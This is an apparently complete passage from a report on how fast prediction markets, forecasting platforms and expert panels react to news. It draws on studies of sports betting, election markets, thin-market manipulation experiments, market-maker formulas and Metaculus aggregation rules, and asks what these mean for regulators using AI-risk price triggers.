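Errors can also cancel out in an average over all goals. Choi and Hui expected people to underreact to unsurprising goals and overreact to shocking ones, and they tested this on the first goals of 2,017 Betfair matches. They measured a goal's surprise as the other team's chance of winning minus the scoring team's chance, one minute before the goal.

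That is roughly what they found. If a strong favorite, 50 points ahead of its opponent, scores first and trades at 85% two minutes later, they estimate that the correct price is about 89%. If an underdog that was 60 points behind scores first and trades at 45%, they estimate that the correct price is about 43%. The evidence for underreaction is much stronger than the evidence for overreaction, because big underdogs seldom score first and the simplest test for overreaction wasn't statistically significant.

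The errors shrank by about 40% a minute and were mostly gone after five minutes. Unlike the errors on Kalshi, they were large enough to profit from. Choi and Hui simulated bets placed two minutes after a goal, backing the scoring team after most goals and betting against it after very surprising ones. These bets earned 2.8% after commission. By six minutes, the profit was too small to distinguish from luck. Unlike in basketball, the amount of betting made no clear difference, perhaps because such matches all attract a lot of money.

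### News that traders read differently

The meaning of political news is often less obvious than that of a goal. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, studied three shocks in Polymarket's contract on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 US presidential election. They had records of 3.7 million trades in the Trump, Biden and Harris contracts, and followed prices from two hours before each shock to four hours after.

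During and after the June debate between Biden and Trump, Trump's price rose by about 11 cents at its peak, but four hours after the debate began it was only 2 cents above where it had started. The July assassination attempt on Trump also raised his price by about 11 cents, and that rise lasted. When Biden withdrew eight days later, trading was extremely heavy, but Trump's price fell by only 4 cents at its lowest point and ended about 2 cents down.

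Tsang and Yang explain the difference partly by who was trading and in which direction. Their index of two-sided trading is

1 − |B − S| / (B + S)

where B is the money spent by people who start a trade by buying and S is the money in trades that sellers start. If buyers account for $900,000 and sellers for $100,000, the index is 0.2. If the amounts are equal, it is 1. The index was highest around Biden's withdrawal, which suggests that traders disagreed about whether it helped or hurt Trump. Some of the news was also old by then, since Harris's price had been climbing for weeks.

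After the debate, by contrast, trading was one-sided at first and then became more balanced. Tsang and Yang take this as a sign that a burst of buying had pushed the price further than the news justified. Traders who stood to lose from a Trump victory were especially active after the debate and more likely to switch sides, so some of the buying probably came from people cutting their losses.

Traders may instead have had a good reason to bring Trump's price back down. The debate lasted 90 minutes, and Biden's very bad night made it more likely that the Democrats would replace him. Without a benchmark, nobody can say which explanation is right, or whether the correct price after the debate was 2 or 11 cents higher.

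Sharp price moves with mostly one-sided trading are common. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, counted 44,976 such moves of at least five points in 2024 and 2025. They don't claim to know which followed real news, but they point out that a market can be accurate on average and still spend hours or days at a price set by a burst of one-sided trading.

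Speed also depends on the platform. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting platforms during the same election and found an average gap of 6.2 points between their prices for the same outcome. Part of that gap is the bookmakers' profit margin, which the paper left in the odds, and part is lag. In any five-minute period, Betfair's price had a 5.4% chance of changing, Polymarket's 1.1%, and the traditional bookmakers' 0.1% to 0.4%. The shooting happened on a Saturday evening, and the bookmakers' odds were out of date until employees updated them by hand. A regulator who relied on a slow platform could therefore see the effect of news later than one who watched the busiest exchanges.

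### A price can settle too close to 50%

When traders disagree, prices can underreact to news even if every trader updates correctly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, prove that this happens when each trader can invest only a limited amount, and that the underreaction grows as traders' initial opinions diverge.

To see why, suppose 1,000 traders have $100 each and their estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each bets everything on the side she considers underpriced. At a price of 50 cents, half the traders buy "yes" and half buy "no", so the money balances. Now everyone hears news that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, and if all the traders had started there, the price would go to 80 cents.

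In the divided market, the price can't reach 80 cents. At that price, "yes" buyers would have to put up 80% of the money, but only the traders who started above 50% would want to buy, and they have half the money. The price settles at 67 cents, where two-thirds of the traders think "yes" is worth buying. None of the traders has misread the news, and in this example waiting won't move the price any further.

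Real political prices do sit too close to 50%. Le examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, and compared prices with how often the events happened. If prices are calibrated, contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. Le fitted the equation

log[π / (1 − π)] = a + b log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the price and π is the actual frequency. When a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The slopes for Kalshi vary a lot with the subject and with how long the contract still has to run:

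| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days left | 2 days to a week left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

With a slope of 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before the deadline corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45. On Kalshi, large political trades took place at less accurate prices than single-contract trades, although Le couldn't reliably confirm this on Polymarket.

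These slopes don't measure lag directly. A market that absorbs evidence slowly will show a slope above 1, because its price hasn't yet moved as far from 50% as it should, but so will a market whose price responds at once and settles at a compromise, like the 67 cents in the example. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides may explain the political figures, but doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

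Either way, a trigger based on price needs to correct for the gap between price and probability. If the slope is 1.73 and a is zero, a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 92%, so a regulator who wants to act at 80% would act too late by waiting for 80 cents. A price of 10 cents corresponds to about 2%, so a trigger meant for 10% would go off much too readily if set at 10 cents. The price needs no correction only at 50 cents. These conversions are rough. Le estimates that about half of the variation among the slopes is statistical noise, and none of the categories is AI.

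### What carries over to AI

Some AI contracts should behave like soccer contracts. If a contract pays out when a company releases a certain model by a certain date, the release settles the question, and the price in a busy market should rise to nearly a dollar within minutes. This rise gives no early warning, because the news that causes it is the release itself.

A warning has to come from contracts on later events, and traders have to interpret what the news means for those events. When a company announces that its new model scores 20 points higher on a difficult test, traders have no agreed way to turn those points into a price. One trader sees a breakthrough, while another suspects that the test questions were in the training data. Both may trade heavily without moving the price much, as happened with Trump's price when Biden withdrew. Even when everyone accepts an AI's proof for one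 famous problem, traders can disagree about how much it should add to the price of a contract on P versus NP.

A delay of a few minutes hardly matters if the response takes weeks to prepare. Regulators could even add a delay on purpose, by setting a trigger to go off only after the price has stayed above the threshold for four hours. They would get the warning four hours later, but the trigger would not go off if the price crossed the threshold only at the peak of the debate jump. A price that settles quickly at the wrong level is a bigger problem, because waiting doesn't fix it. Le's figures give a rough idea of how far off election prices are likely to be, but AI contracts have no comparable record.

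AI markets may also attract too little money to absorb news quickly. The fastest responses came from markets with over a million pounds bet on a single match, and Choi and Hui expect errors to last longer where people trade less and contracts run for longer. Most of Polymarket's trading is on subjects other than AI, so few AI contracts are likely to be traded as heavily as those on a top soccer match.

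## What happens to the delay when few people trade?

Traders in busy markets correct most errors within minutes because many of them are watching and stand to profit. In a thin market, as most AI markets probably are, the same error can last for months because correcting it earns too little to be worth the effort.

### Why a quiet market stays wrong

On most exchanges, a trade needs two people who are interested in the same contract at the same time. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which only one person has any information about an event and everyone else knows they have none. Nobody will take the other side of her trade, so the price never reflects what she knows. Other traders could leave offers open for her to accept, but that is risky in a market with few visitors. When news changes what a contract is worth, somebody immediately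 accepts any old offer that has become too generous, and nobody accepts the ones that have become stingy.

Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula. A sponsor covers its losses. For a yes-or-no question, the price of a "yes" share is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far. The sponsor chooses b, a sum of money that determines how hard it is to move the price. It follows from this formula that a trader who buys "yes" shares until the price rises from p₀ to p₁ pays

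b × ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)]

Suppose b is $100, the price is 10%, and a trader has worked out that the right probability is 60%. Moving the price to 60% costs her 100 × ln(0.9/0.4), or about $81, and buys her 260 shares that pay a dollar each if the event happens. At a probability of 60%, those shares are worth $156 on average, so she expects a profit of $75. She also has a 40% chance of losing her $81.

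That is a good return on $81 but poor pay for research. If it took her two days to read the technical reports and work out the 60%, she would have earned more in most other jobs. She also had to do the reading before she knew whether it would be useful.

A larger b makes the research worthwhile, but it also raises the amount of money she needs:

| b | Cost of moving the price from 10% to 60% | Expected profit | Price after spending only $81 | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
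|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $81 | $75 | 60% | $230 |
| $1,000 | $811 | $751 | 17% | $2,303 |
| $10,000 | $8,109 | $7,507 | 10.7% | $23,026 |

With b at $10,000, a student who has discovered the truth but has only $81 can barely move the price. The price stays wrong until someone with $8,000 also learns the truth. So a small b gives people too little reason to look for information, but with a large b, people who have information may be unable to make the price reflect it.

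The last part of a correction also earns a trader very little. In the $100 market, a trader who believes the probability is 60% can spend $59 to move the price to 50%, for an expected profit of $73. To move it the last ten points, she would have to risk another $22 for an expected gain of $2. A cautious trader will stop early, so a trigger set at 55% won't go off, even though the only informed person in the market thinks the probability is higher than that.

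### A five-point push in 817 markets

The best evidence on how long thin markets stay wrong comes from an experiment on Manifold, a site where anyone can create a market and people trade in a play currency called mana. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in about a third of the markets until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another third until it fell by 5 points, and left the rest alone. They then watched whether other traders reversed the changes. The bets contained no information, so any lasting effect on the price was an error.

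Rasooly and Rozzi placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and checked them once more after 60 days. Many of the markets were about American politics, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, or the speed of AI development. They left out markets with fewer than ten traders, markets less than a week old, and markets where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, which users could convert into a $2 charitable donation at the time.

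The bets created a gap of 10 points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Some markets had resolved by day 60, which removes any error in their prices. In the markets still open, 59% of the gap remained.

Most of the first month's recovery came in the first week, and then it nearly stopped. Rasooly and Rozzi's model of the market may explain why. They simulated eleven traders with equal funds and opinions spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After a 5-point push, some traders sold and others bet against the new price, but none was willing to risk enough to reverse the push fully, and the price settled after recovering about 40%. When the traders also treated the price as evidence and moved their opinions toward it, the price recovered less, and when they trusted it completely, it didn't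 recover at all.

Traders also have little reason to correct small errors. In Hanson's market with b at $100, a trader who knows that a price of 55% should be 50% expects to earn about 50 cents by correcting it.

Markets recovered faster when people were already using them. Markets where somebody had traded in the 24 hours before the bet had lost 51% of the error after a week, compared with 19% for the others. Markets with at least the median number of traders lost 33%, and those with fewer lost 17%. The quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average) lost 37%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus lost 47%, against 23% for the rest, presumably because traders could compare the price with an outside number. The difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the evidence for the Metaculus and number-of-traders differences is weak,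 since they are significant only at the 10% level. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways that make errors easier to spot.

In their plan for a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi report that only 104 of the markets in the "yes" and "no" groups, or roughly one in five, had seen any trading in the day before the bet.

### What play money shows about real money

Nobody on Manifold was trading for cash, so these results might not hold when real money is at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi could test this when Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, while keeping the same site and pricing formula. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they pushed prices by 4 points in 110 of these markets, at an average cost of $15.72 per bet.

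The 8-point gap narrowed but was still there on each of the six days with full data. Recovery looked faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also more active. Among markets with trading in the previous day, 43% of the error disappeared in the cash version and 51% in the play-money version. With only 110 markets, that difference could easily be due to chance. So real money seems to matter less than whether anyone is trading.

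This doesn't settle what would happen in a market with millions of dollars in it. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer there, because undoing it costs more and because other traders might assume that anyone who spent so much knew something. But large markets also attract professional traders, who have more money and watch prices all day. The soccer and basketball results suggest that the professionals' influence is stronger than these effects in sport, where everyone can see the score. Nobody has run the experiment in a large market on a vague question.

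A random push also differs from news, which makes the old price wrong and gives people a reason to visit the market. Suppose a thin market absorbed news at the rate Manifold's traders removed the random bets, and that news should have lifted a forecast from 10% to 80%. After 60 days, the forecast would be at about 41%, still short of a 50% trigger. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for an error of 70 points, because traders gain much more by correcting it than by correcting an error of five points. It is more realistic for the small pieces of evidence that arrive between big announcements, each of which should move the price by only a few points.

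### More liquidity doesn't always mean more speed

In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) found that prices in liquid markets took in information more slowly than prices in illiquid ones and were no better calibrated, so adding money to a thin market may not make it faster. He used over three years of data from TradeSports, an exchange where people traded one-day contracts on sports results and stock indexes. He counted a contract as liquid if the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was small, if many offers were standing, or if people had traded a lot of it.

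The effect was sizable. In an earlier draft, *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?* (2007), Tetlock considers a contract priced at 55 that will end at 100. Narrowing the gap between the best buy and sell offers from 4 points to 2 improves liquidity enough, on average, to keep the price from reaching 60 in the next half hour.

He attributes this to many people leaving offers standing without thinking about what others may know. When news arrives, informed traders have to buy up these old offers before the price can move. Offers accepted during eventful periods lost money on average for the people who had made them, which fits this account. The old offers have the same effect as a large b in Hanson's formula, where each dollar moves the price less.

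Liquidity might look harmful only because traders withdraw their offers when they expect news, so that prices move most when there are few offers. To address this, Tetlock used TradeSports' 2004 changes to its fees and minimum price steps, which affected liquidity but were unrelated to the news. This makes the finding hard to dismiss, although he notes that the size of the effect depends on which months he includes.

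The result is weak evidence about very thin markets, because Tetlock dropped observations with less than $100 in past trading, less than $100 in standing offers, or a gap of more than 10 points between the best offers to buy and sell. The average market in Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment had seen about $19 worth of trading, so few of their markets would have qualified. Tetlock's contracts also lasted a day and concerned events that people were watching live. Together, the two studies suggest that going from almost no traders to a few dozen speeds up a market, but that beyond some point, more standing offers can slow it down.

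*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in the national, state and Senate races it examined. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were the exception. They had low trading volume and were less accurate. They also ran for only six days, so traders had less time to correct the prices.

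### Contracts that run for years

Even a rich and well-informed trader may not buy a contract that resolves far in the future, because her money would be locked up until then. The wait lowers what people will pay for both "yes" and "no", so prices can be wrong in either direction.

Suppose the right probability is 5%, the exchange pays no interest on stakes, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar due in five years is then worth 82 cents today. A five-year "yes" share is worth 5% of that, or 4.1 cents, so nobody has a reason to buy it above that price. A "no" share is worth 95% of 82 cents, or 78 cents, so nobody has a reason to bet against the event unless "yes" costs more than 22 cents. The price could be anywhere between 4 and 22 cents, and a trader who knew the exact probability and planned to hold to the end would expect to earn more from the 4% return than from betting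 either way.

| Time until payment | Buying "yes" pays only below | Buying "no" pays only when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 3 years | 4.4 cents | 15.5 cents |
| 5 years | 4.1 cents | 21.9 cents |

At five years, this range is 18 cents wide whatever the probability. A five-year price of 30 cents fits a probability of about 37% if buyers of "yes" set it, and 15% if buyers of "no" did. Traders can narrow the range if they expect to sell early at a better price, but in a thin market they can't count on finding a buyer.

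An exchange can fix much of this by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a holding reward in 2025 for a limited set of long-term contracts. The range closes if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere, but a rate one percentage point lower still leaves a range of about 5 cents on a five-year contract.

This is a smaller problem for Abaluck's scheme, whose longest horizon is a year. If it pays no interest, a one-year contract on an event with a 10% chance could still trade anywhere from 9.6 to 13.5 cents. The problem would be much worse for a regulator who wanted a market forecast about AI in 2031.

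### Why a price of a few cents is the hardest to read

The probability that triggers a government's response to a possible disaster has to be low, because waiting for a 50% chance of catastrophe would be too late. But market prices contain the least information when probabilities are low.

The main reason is the cost of betting against an unlikely event. Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026) point out in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* that someone who sells a claim for 5 cents has to lock up another 95 cents until the question resolves. Few people want to do that to gain at most 5 cents, so there are few standing offers. Li and colleagues looked at active Polymarket markets with one side priced below 5 cents. In 93% of them, a buyer couldn't get 100,000 shares of that side for less than twice the quoted price. At a quoted price of 4 cents a share,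 this fairly modest $4,000 order would cost at least $8,000, if the buyer could find enough sellers.

Under Hanson's formula, with b at $100, raising the price from 2% to 4% costs $2. A trader who knows that 2% was right, and who holds no shares, has to put up $69 to bring it back down, and she expects to earn only 63 cents. So one enthusiast can double the apparent risk, and other traders have little incentive to put up the money needed to correct it. Somebody could also use this weakness to set off a low trigger on purpose.

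Quoted prices are also less precise for low-priced contracts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured the distance from the midpoint to the best offer in 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. For contracts near 50 cents, it was typically about 4% of the price, so a trader could sell at 48 cents and buy at 52. For contracts below 10 cents, it was 13% to 18%, so a contract with a midpoint of 5 cents might have a best bid of 4.2 cents and a best offer of 5.8. That gap is smaller in cents, but a regulator cares about the ratio, because a 6% risk of disaster is 1.5 times as bad as a 4% risk.

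Interest also affects prices, and prices in political markets tend to sit too close to 50%, so a price of 5 cents could mean a probability of 1% or 6%. Prices are even less informative for human extinction, because a buyer who turned out to be right would not be alive to collect.

Li and colleagues propose a cheaper way to bet against rare events. Instead of locking up nearly a dollar for every claim, one shared fund would back claims on many unlikely events at once, since few of them will happen together. For 100 independent events, each with a 2% chance, they calculate that a dollar in the fund could back $55 of claims, compared with about a dollar under the usual rules. If too many of the events happened, the winners would get only part of their money.

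The saving depends on the events being independent. Contracts on AI disasters are a bad fit because a single dangerous model could cause several disasters. The fund would have to mix these contracts with ones on unrelated risks, such as earthquakes. It would also price its contracts using somebody else's probability estimates. Li and colleagues describe it as a backstop for liquidity and leave price discovery to other markets. A buyer could place a large bet more cheaply through the fund, but a regulator would learn nothing new from the quoted price.

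### How much money is in AI contracts

People have traded nearly $100 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket since the two exchanges opened, according to Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*. But the article also found that trading in financial and economic contracts was patchy, and that single trades moved their prices a lot. Those contracts have obvious professional users, so AI contracts are unlikely to be more liquid.

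Of the 600 markets in Dubach's sample, 58% were about cryptocurrency and 24% about sport, leaving 18% for politics, economics, AI and everything else. Small trades can move the price of an AI contract a lot. In March 2026, a few hundred dollars would have pushed a Polymarket contract on Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation from 90% to 75%. Other traders might have pushed it back within the hour, but anyone who looked in the meantime would have seen a large drop with no news behind it.

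Many AI contracts are also on the wrong questions for a regulator. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh complain that Polymarket's are coarse, citing one on which company will have the best model at the end of June. Such a contract can attract plenty of money without providing any information about danger, because some company will have the best model whether or not the models are dangerous. Manifold has far more variety, since its users can create a market on almost anything, but a typical market in Rasooly and Rozzi's main sample had only a couple of dozen traders.

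A regulator therefore can't judge whether the price of an AI contract is reliable by the size of the exchange. Before taking a move seriously, she would need to know how many people had traded that contract recently and how much money it would take to move the price back. Both are easy to look up, and a trigger could require a minimum of each. But such a trigger would not fire when the market was thin, even if the price was right.

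### Paying people to trade

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh think the markets that governments need don't exist because markets with few traders struggle to attract more. Prices in these markets are bad, and traders can't buy or sell without moving them, so they stay away. Companies could get trading started by using the contracts as insurance against the effects of AI, but so far they haven't shown much interest.

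Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh therefore want sponsors such as AI labs to pay for the early trading. A sponsor could put up money on both sides of a contract to give others somebody to trade with, but it would lose money when better-informed traders took its offers. They prefer a scheme in which the sponsor deposits a sum and the exchange uses it to reward people who post good offers. The traders still risk their own money, unlike the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Once enough people are trading, the market might keep going without the subsidy. Polymarket already offers sponsorship, and *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a liquidity incentive program at Kalshi.

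They don't know how much money this would take and would like to run experiments to find out. Hanson's formula gives a rough estimate for his type of market. To make the correction from 10% to 60% worth $5,000 to the person who discovers it, b has to be about $6,700. The sponsor could then lose up to about $15,000 on the contract. But if the starting price of 10% is right, such large corrections are rare, and Hanson shows that the expected loss is at most b times the entropy of the starting probabilities, a measure of how uncertain they are. That comes to about $2,200. A hundred such contracts would cost around $220,000 on average, a small sum for a large AI company. It is harder to say whether $5,000 would get a good analyst to spend a week on an AI question, and several analysts competing for the same reward would each expect less.

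A sponsor also has to decide at which prices to provide the most liquidity. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, prove that if two automated market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can offer more liquidity than the other at every price. For a given maximum loss, more liquidity near 5% therefore means less at some other price. A sponsor who cares about a trigger at 5% should probably accept that tradeoff, although traders will then need more money to move the price past the trigger.

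Tetlock's results suggest that rewarding people simply for posting offers can delay price changes. The offers make the market look healthy, with plenty of depth and a narrow gap between buying and selling prices, but informed traders have to trade through all of them before the price moves. Hanson's market maker has the same drawback when b is large, but its subsidy goes to whoever moves the price toward the truth. On an ordinary exchange, some of the sponsor's rewards for posting offers will go to people who have done no research.

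Sponsors also choose which contracts exist. An AI lab may be happy to pay for a market on employment in accounting, the kind of contract Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh mostly have in mind. It has much less reason to pay for one on whether its own next model will cause a serious accident, so a regulator who wants that price will probably need another source of funding.

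## Why do forecasting platforms and panels move slowly?

In a market, one well-informed trader with enough money can correct the price alone. On a forecasting platform, her forecast is one of many, so the published number hardly moves until other people revise their forecasts too. The delay depends partly on how the platform combines forecasts and partly on how readily people change their minds.

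### How many entries it takes to move a median

Metaculus keeps only the latest entry from each forecaster and numbers these entries from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Entry number i gets a weight proportional to

e^√i

and the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. On a question with 300 forecasters, the newest entry counts about 24 times as much as entry number 200. The rule of thumb is that if N people have forecast, roughly √N of them have to update to change the number substantially. That is 4 or 5 people out of 20, and 17 out of 300.

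Moving the median all the way to a new level takes slightly more updates. Suppose everyone forecasts about 10%, and then news makes 80% the right answer. The median can't reach 80% until the updated entries hold half of the weight. According to the formula, that takes 5 updates with 20 forecasters and 23 with 300. Without the weighting, the median would need 151 updates out of 300.

Converting this into time requires knowing how fast entries arrive. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on six Metaculus questions over about ten weeks in 2022. That is 20 to 30 entries a week per question, depending on how one counts the questions that ended early. But the outbreak was moving fast, and Metaculus had advertised the questions to its whole mailing list. A question that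 nobody is promoting might get two entries a week.

| Forecasters | Updates needed for half the weight | Time at 25 entries a week | Time at 2 entries a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 to 2 days | 2.5 weeks |
| 100 | 13 | 4 days | 6.5 weeks |
| 300 | 23 | 6 days | 11.5 weeks |

So the rule delays the forecast on a popular question by about a week when people are paying attention, and by nearly three months when they aren't. These are best-case figures, which assume that every new entry comes from a different person who has taken in the news.

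The median starts to move before the new entries hold half the weight. After 17 updates out of 300, they hold 41%, which pushes the median up to about the 85th percentile of the old entries. This is a big change if the old entries ranged widely. If nearly all of them were close to 10%, the median barely moves until the 23rd update, then jumps to 80%.

Good Judgment Open, another public platform, instead uses the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, according to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). If 300 people have one forecast each, the mean covers 120 forecasts. It starts rising with the first update and passes 20% after 18 updates, but passes 50% only after 69. A regulator with a low trigger would therefore get a warning slightly sooner from Good Judgment Open's rule, but one with a trigger of 50% would get it much sooner from Metaculus's.

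A cleverer rule could work with fewer updates. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) proposes one that looks for sudden breaks in the entries. The rule sorts entries into five bands of probability and calculates, for each past moment, the probability that the entries before and after it follow different distributions. It then removes most of the weight from entries made before a likely break. Suppose ten entries in a row fall between 0% and 20%, and the next three fall between 60% and 80%. If every mix of bands was equally plausible beforehand, that sequence is about 19 times as likely with a break after the tenth entry as with no break.

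Their running example is a 2017 question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. After a burst of higher forecasts that August, their rule gave the later forecasts weights of at least 0.8 and the earlier ones less than 0.25. Across 650 Metaculus questions, it was more accurate than the standard rules, but it still needs people to submit new forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues assume that a significant change prompts about ten people to update. On a question with 300 forecasters, Metaculus' formula would give those ten updates only 27% of the weight.

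### Stale forecasts

Most people who enter a forecast don't come back to it. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a forum post, examined 1,846 users of PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists. A third of them made only one prediction, and three people made 51% of the 9,230 updates. A reader with experience of both sites thought Metaculus was only slightly better.

In *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, Metaculus acknowledges that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduces a button for confirming an old forecast. It now also withdraws a forecast automatically if its author hasn't updated or confirmed it within 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the author has chosen a different limit. By default, a stale forecast can therefore stay for about five weeks on a one-year question and a whole year on a ten-year question. This means the long-range AI questions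 that a regulator would most want to watch keep old forecasts the longest.

The button for confirming an old forecast also has a drawback. A confirmed forecast counts as new, and the newest forecasts get the most weight. That is appropriate if the forecaster has read the news and still believes her number, but if she clicked only because she got a reminder email, the platform treats an outdated opinion as current.

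Withdrawals can also move the community prediction even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example on Metaculus' help page, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls from 60% to 50%. One withdrawal hardly matters among hundreds of forecasters, but it could turn off an alarm on a question with only a few.

### Panels that answer in rounds

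A panel's forecast can't change between rounds, so whether it gives warning in time depends on when the next round falls. If a panel answers every 13 weeks and decisive evidence appears eight weeks before an event, the chance that a new round falls within those eight weeks is 8/13, or 62%. If the organizers also need four weeks to collect and publish the answers, the round has to start within the first four weeks, and the chance drops to 31%. For a yearly panel with the same publishing time, it is 8%.

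Panels can run rounds much more often in an emergency. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), McAndrew, Reich and colleagues surveyed experts in modeling infectious disease 13 times between February and May 2020, or nearly once a week. Busy specialists probably would not do that for years in case something happens. Calling an extra round only after major news would take less of their time, but then somebody has to notice the news and judge it important, which is part of the panel's job.

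### What the daily record of Metaculus shows

If platforms were generally slow, their forecasts should show momentum from one day to the next. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for this in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and mostly found reversals instead, especially on the small, noisy questions.

On the largest questions, the author estimated a correlation of about 0.1 between one day's change and the next, which disappeared over two days. He said he had to "torture the data" to find any momentum, and he wasn't convinced it was real.

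This is fairly strong evidence against a constant, gradual lag. If news arrives unpredictably and the published forecast closes a share k of the remaining gap each day, the correlation between successive daily changes is

1 − k

A forecast that closes 20% of the gap each week closes about 3% a day, so the correlation between successive daily changes would be 0.97. A correlation of 0.1 means closing 90% of the gap within a day. Noise could hide some momentum by adding reversals, but a slow drift should then be easier to detect over two days than over one, because the drift adds up while the noise stays the same size. The drift was no clearer over two days.

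The momentum test is much weaker evidence about big jumps. Most days bring no important news, so an average over 1,000 questions mainly describes ordinary days. A median can also be late without moving gradually. If it stays near 10% for five weeks while updates accumulate, then jumps to 80%, the test finds almost no momentum even though the forecast was five weeks late. Like Augenblick and Rabin's movement test, the momentum test also can't detect a crowd that never reacts to evidence.

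### Why people hold back

Experiments give good reason to expect individuals to update slowly, at least on strong evidence. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards studied how people revise their opinions about bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds come to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 97%, but people typically answered between 70% and 80%.

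Edwards called this conservatism. Yet other experiments found people jumping to conclusions from tiny samples. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe how Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reconciled the two findings in 1992. People respond mainly to how striking the evidence looks and too little to how much of it there is. Suppose a coin is biased 70% toward either heads or tails. People find four heads in five flips more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the longer run is stronger evidence that the coin favors heads. Only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, and it is three in the short run and four in the long one, which makes the probability of a heads bias 93% and 97% respectively.

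Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's finding about weak and strong signals fits this pattern. It suggests that someone forecasting AI will respond too much to one impressive demonstration and too little to twenty modest improvements that together are stronger evidence.

Anchoring adds to the problem. In an experiment from 1974, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, though the number had nothing to do with the question.

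The community prediction on Metaculus contains real information, so it is sensible for forecasters to take it into account on most days. But on the day of big news, it mostly reflects forecasts made before the news. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't bias later ones, but it doesn't hide it again after news. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports that its author is slow to update on questions he doesn't follow closely. He tends to revise his forecast when one of them reaches the front page, usually toward the community prediction.

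Anchoring lengthens the delay caused by the combining rule. In the earlier example, 300 forecasters are all at 10% when news makes 80% the correct forecast. Suppose each person who updates enters a number halfway between their own view and the community median on the screen. The first 23 people enter 45%, which moves the median to 45%. The next people see 45% and enter about 63%, and the median reaches that level after another 23 updates. A trigger at 50% therefore needs 46 updates instead of 23, which takes nearly half a year at two updates a week.

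### When the world itself changes

In Edwards's experiments, the bag stayed the same. Massey and Wu studied the harder problem of telling whether a process has changed or has merely produced an odd result. This is closer to the problem a forecaster faces after a possible breakthrough.

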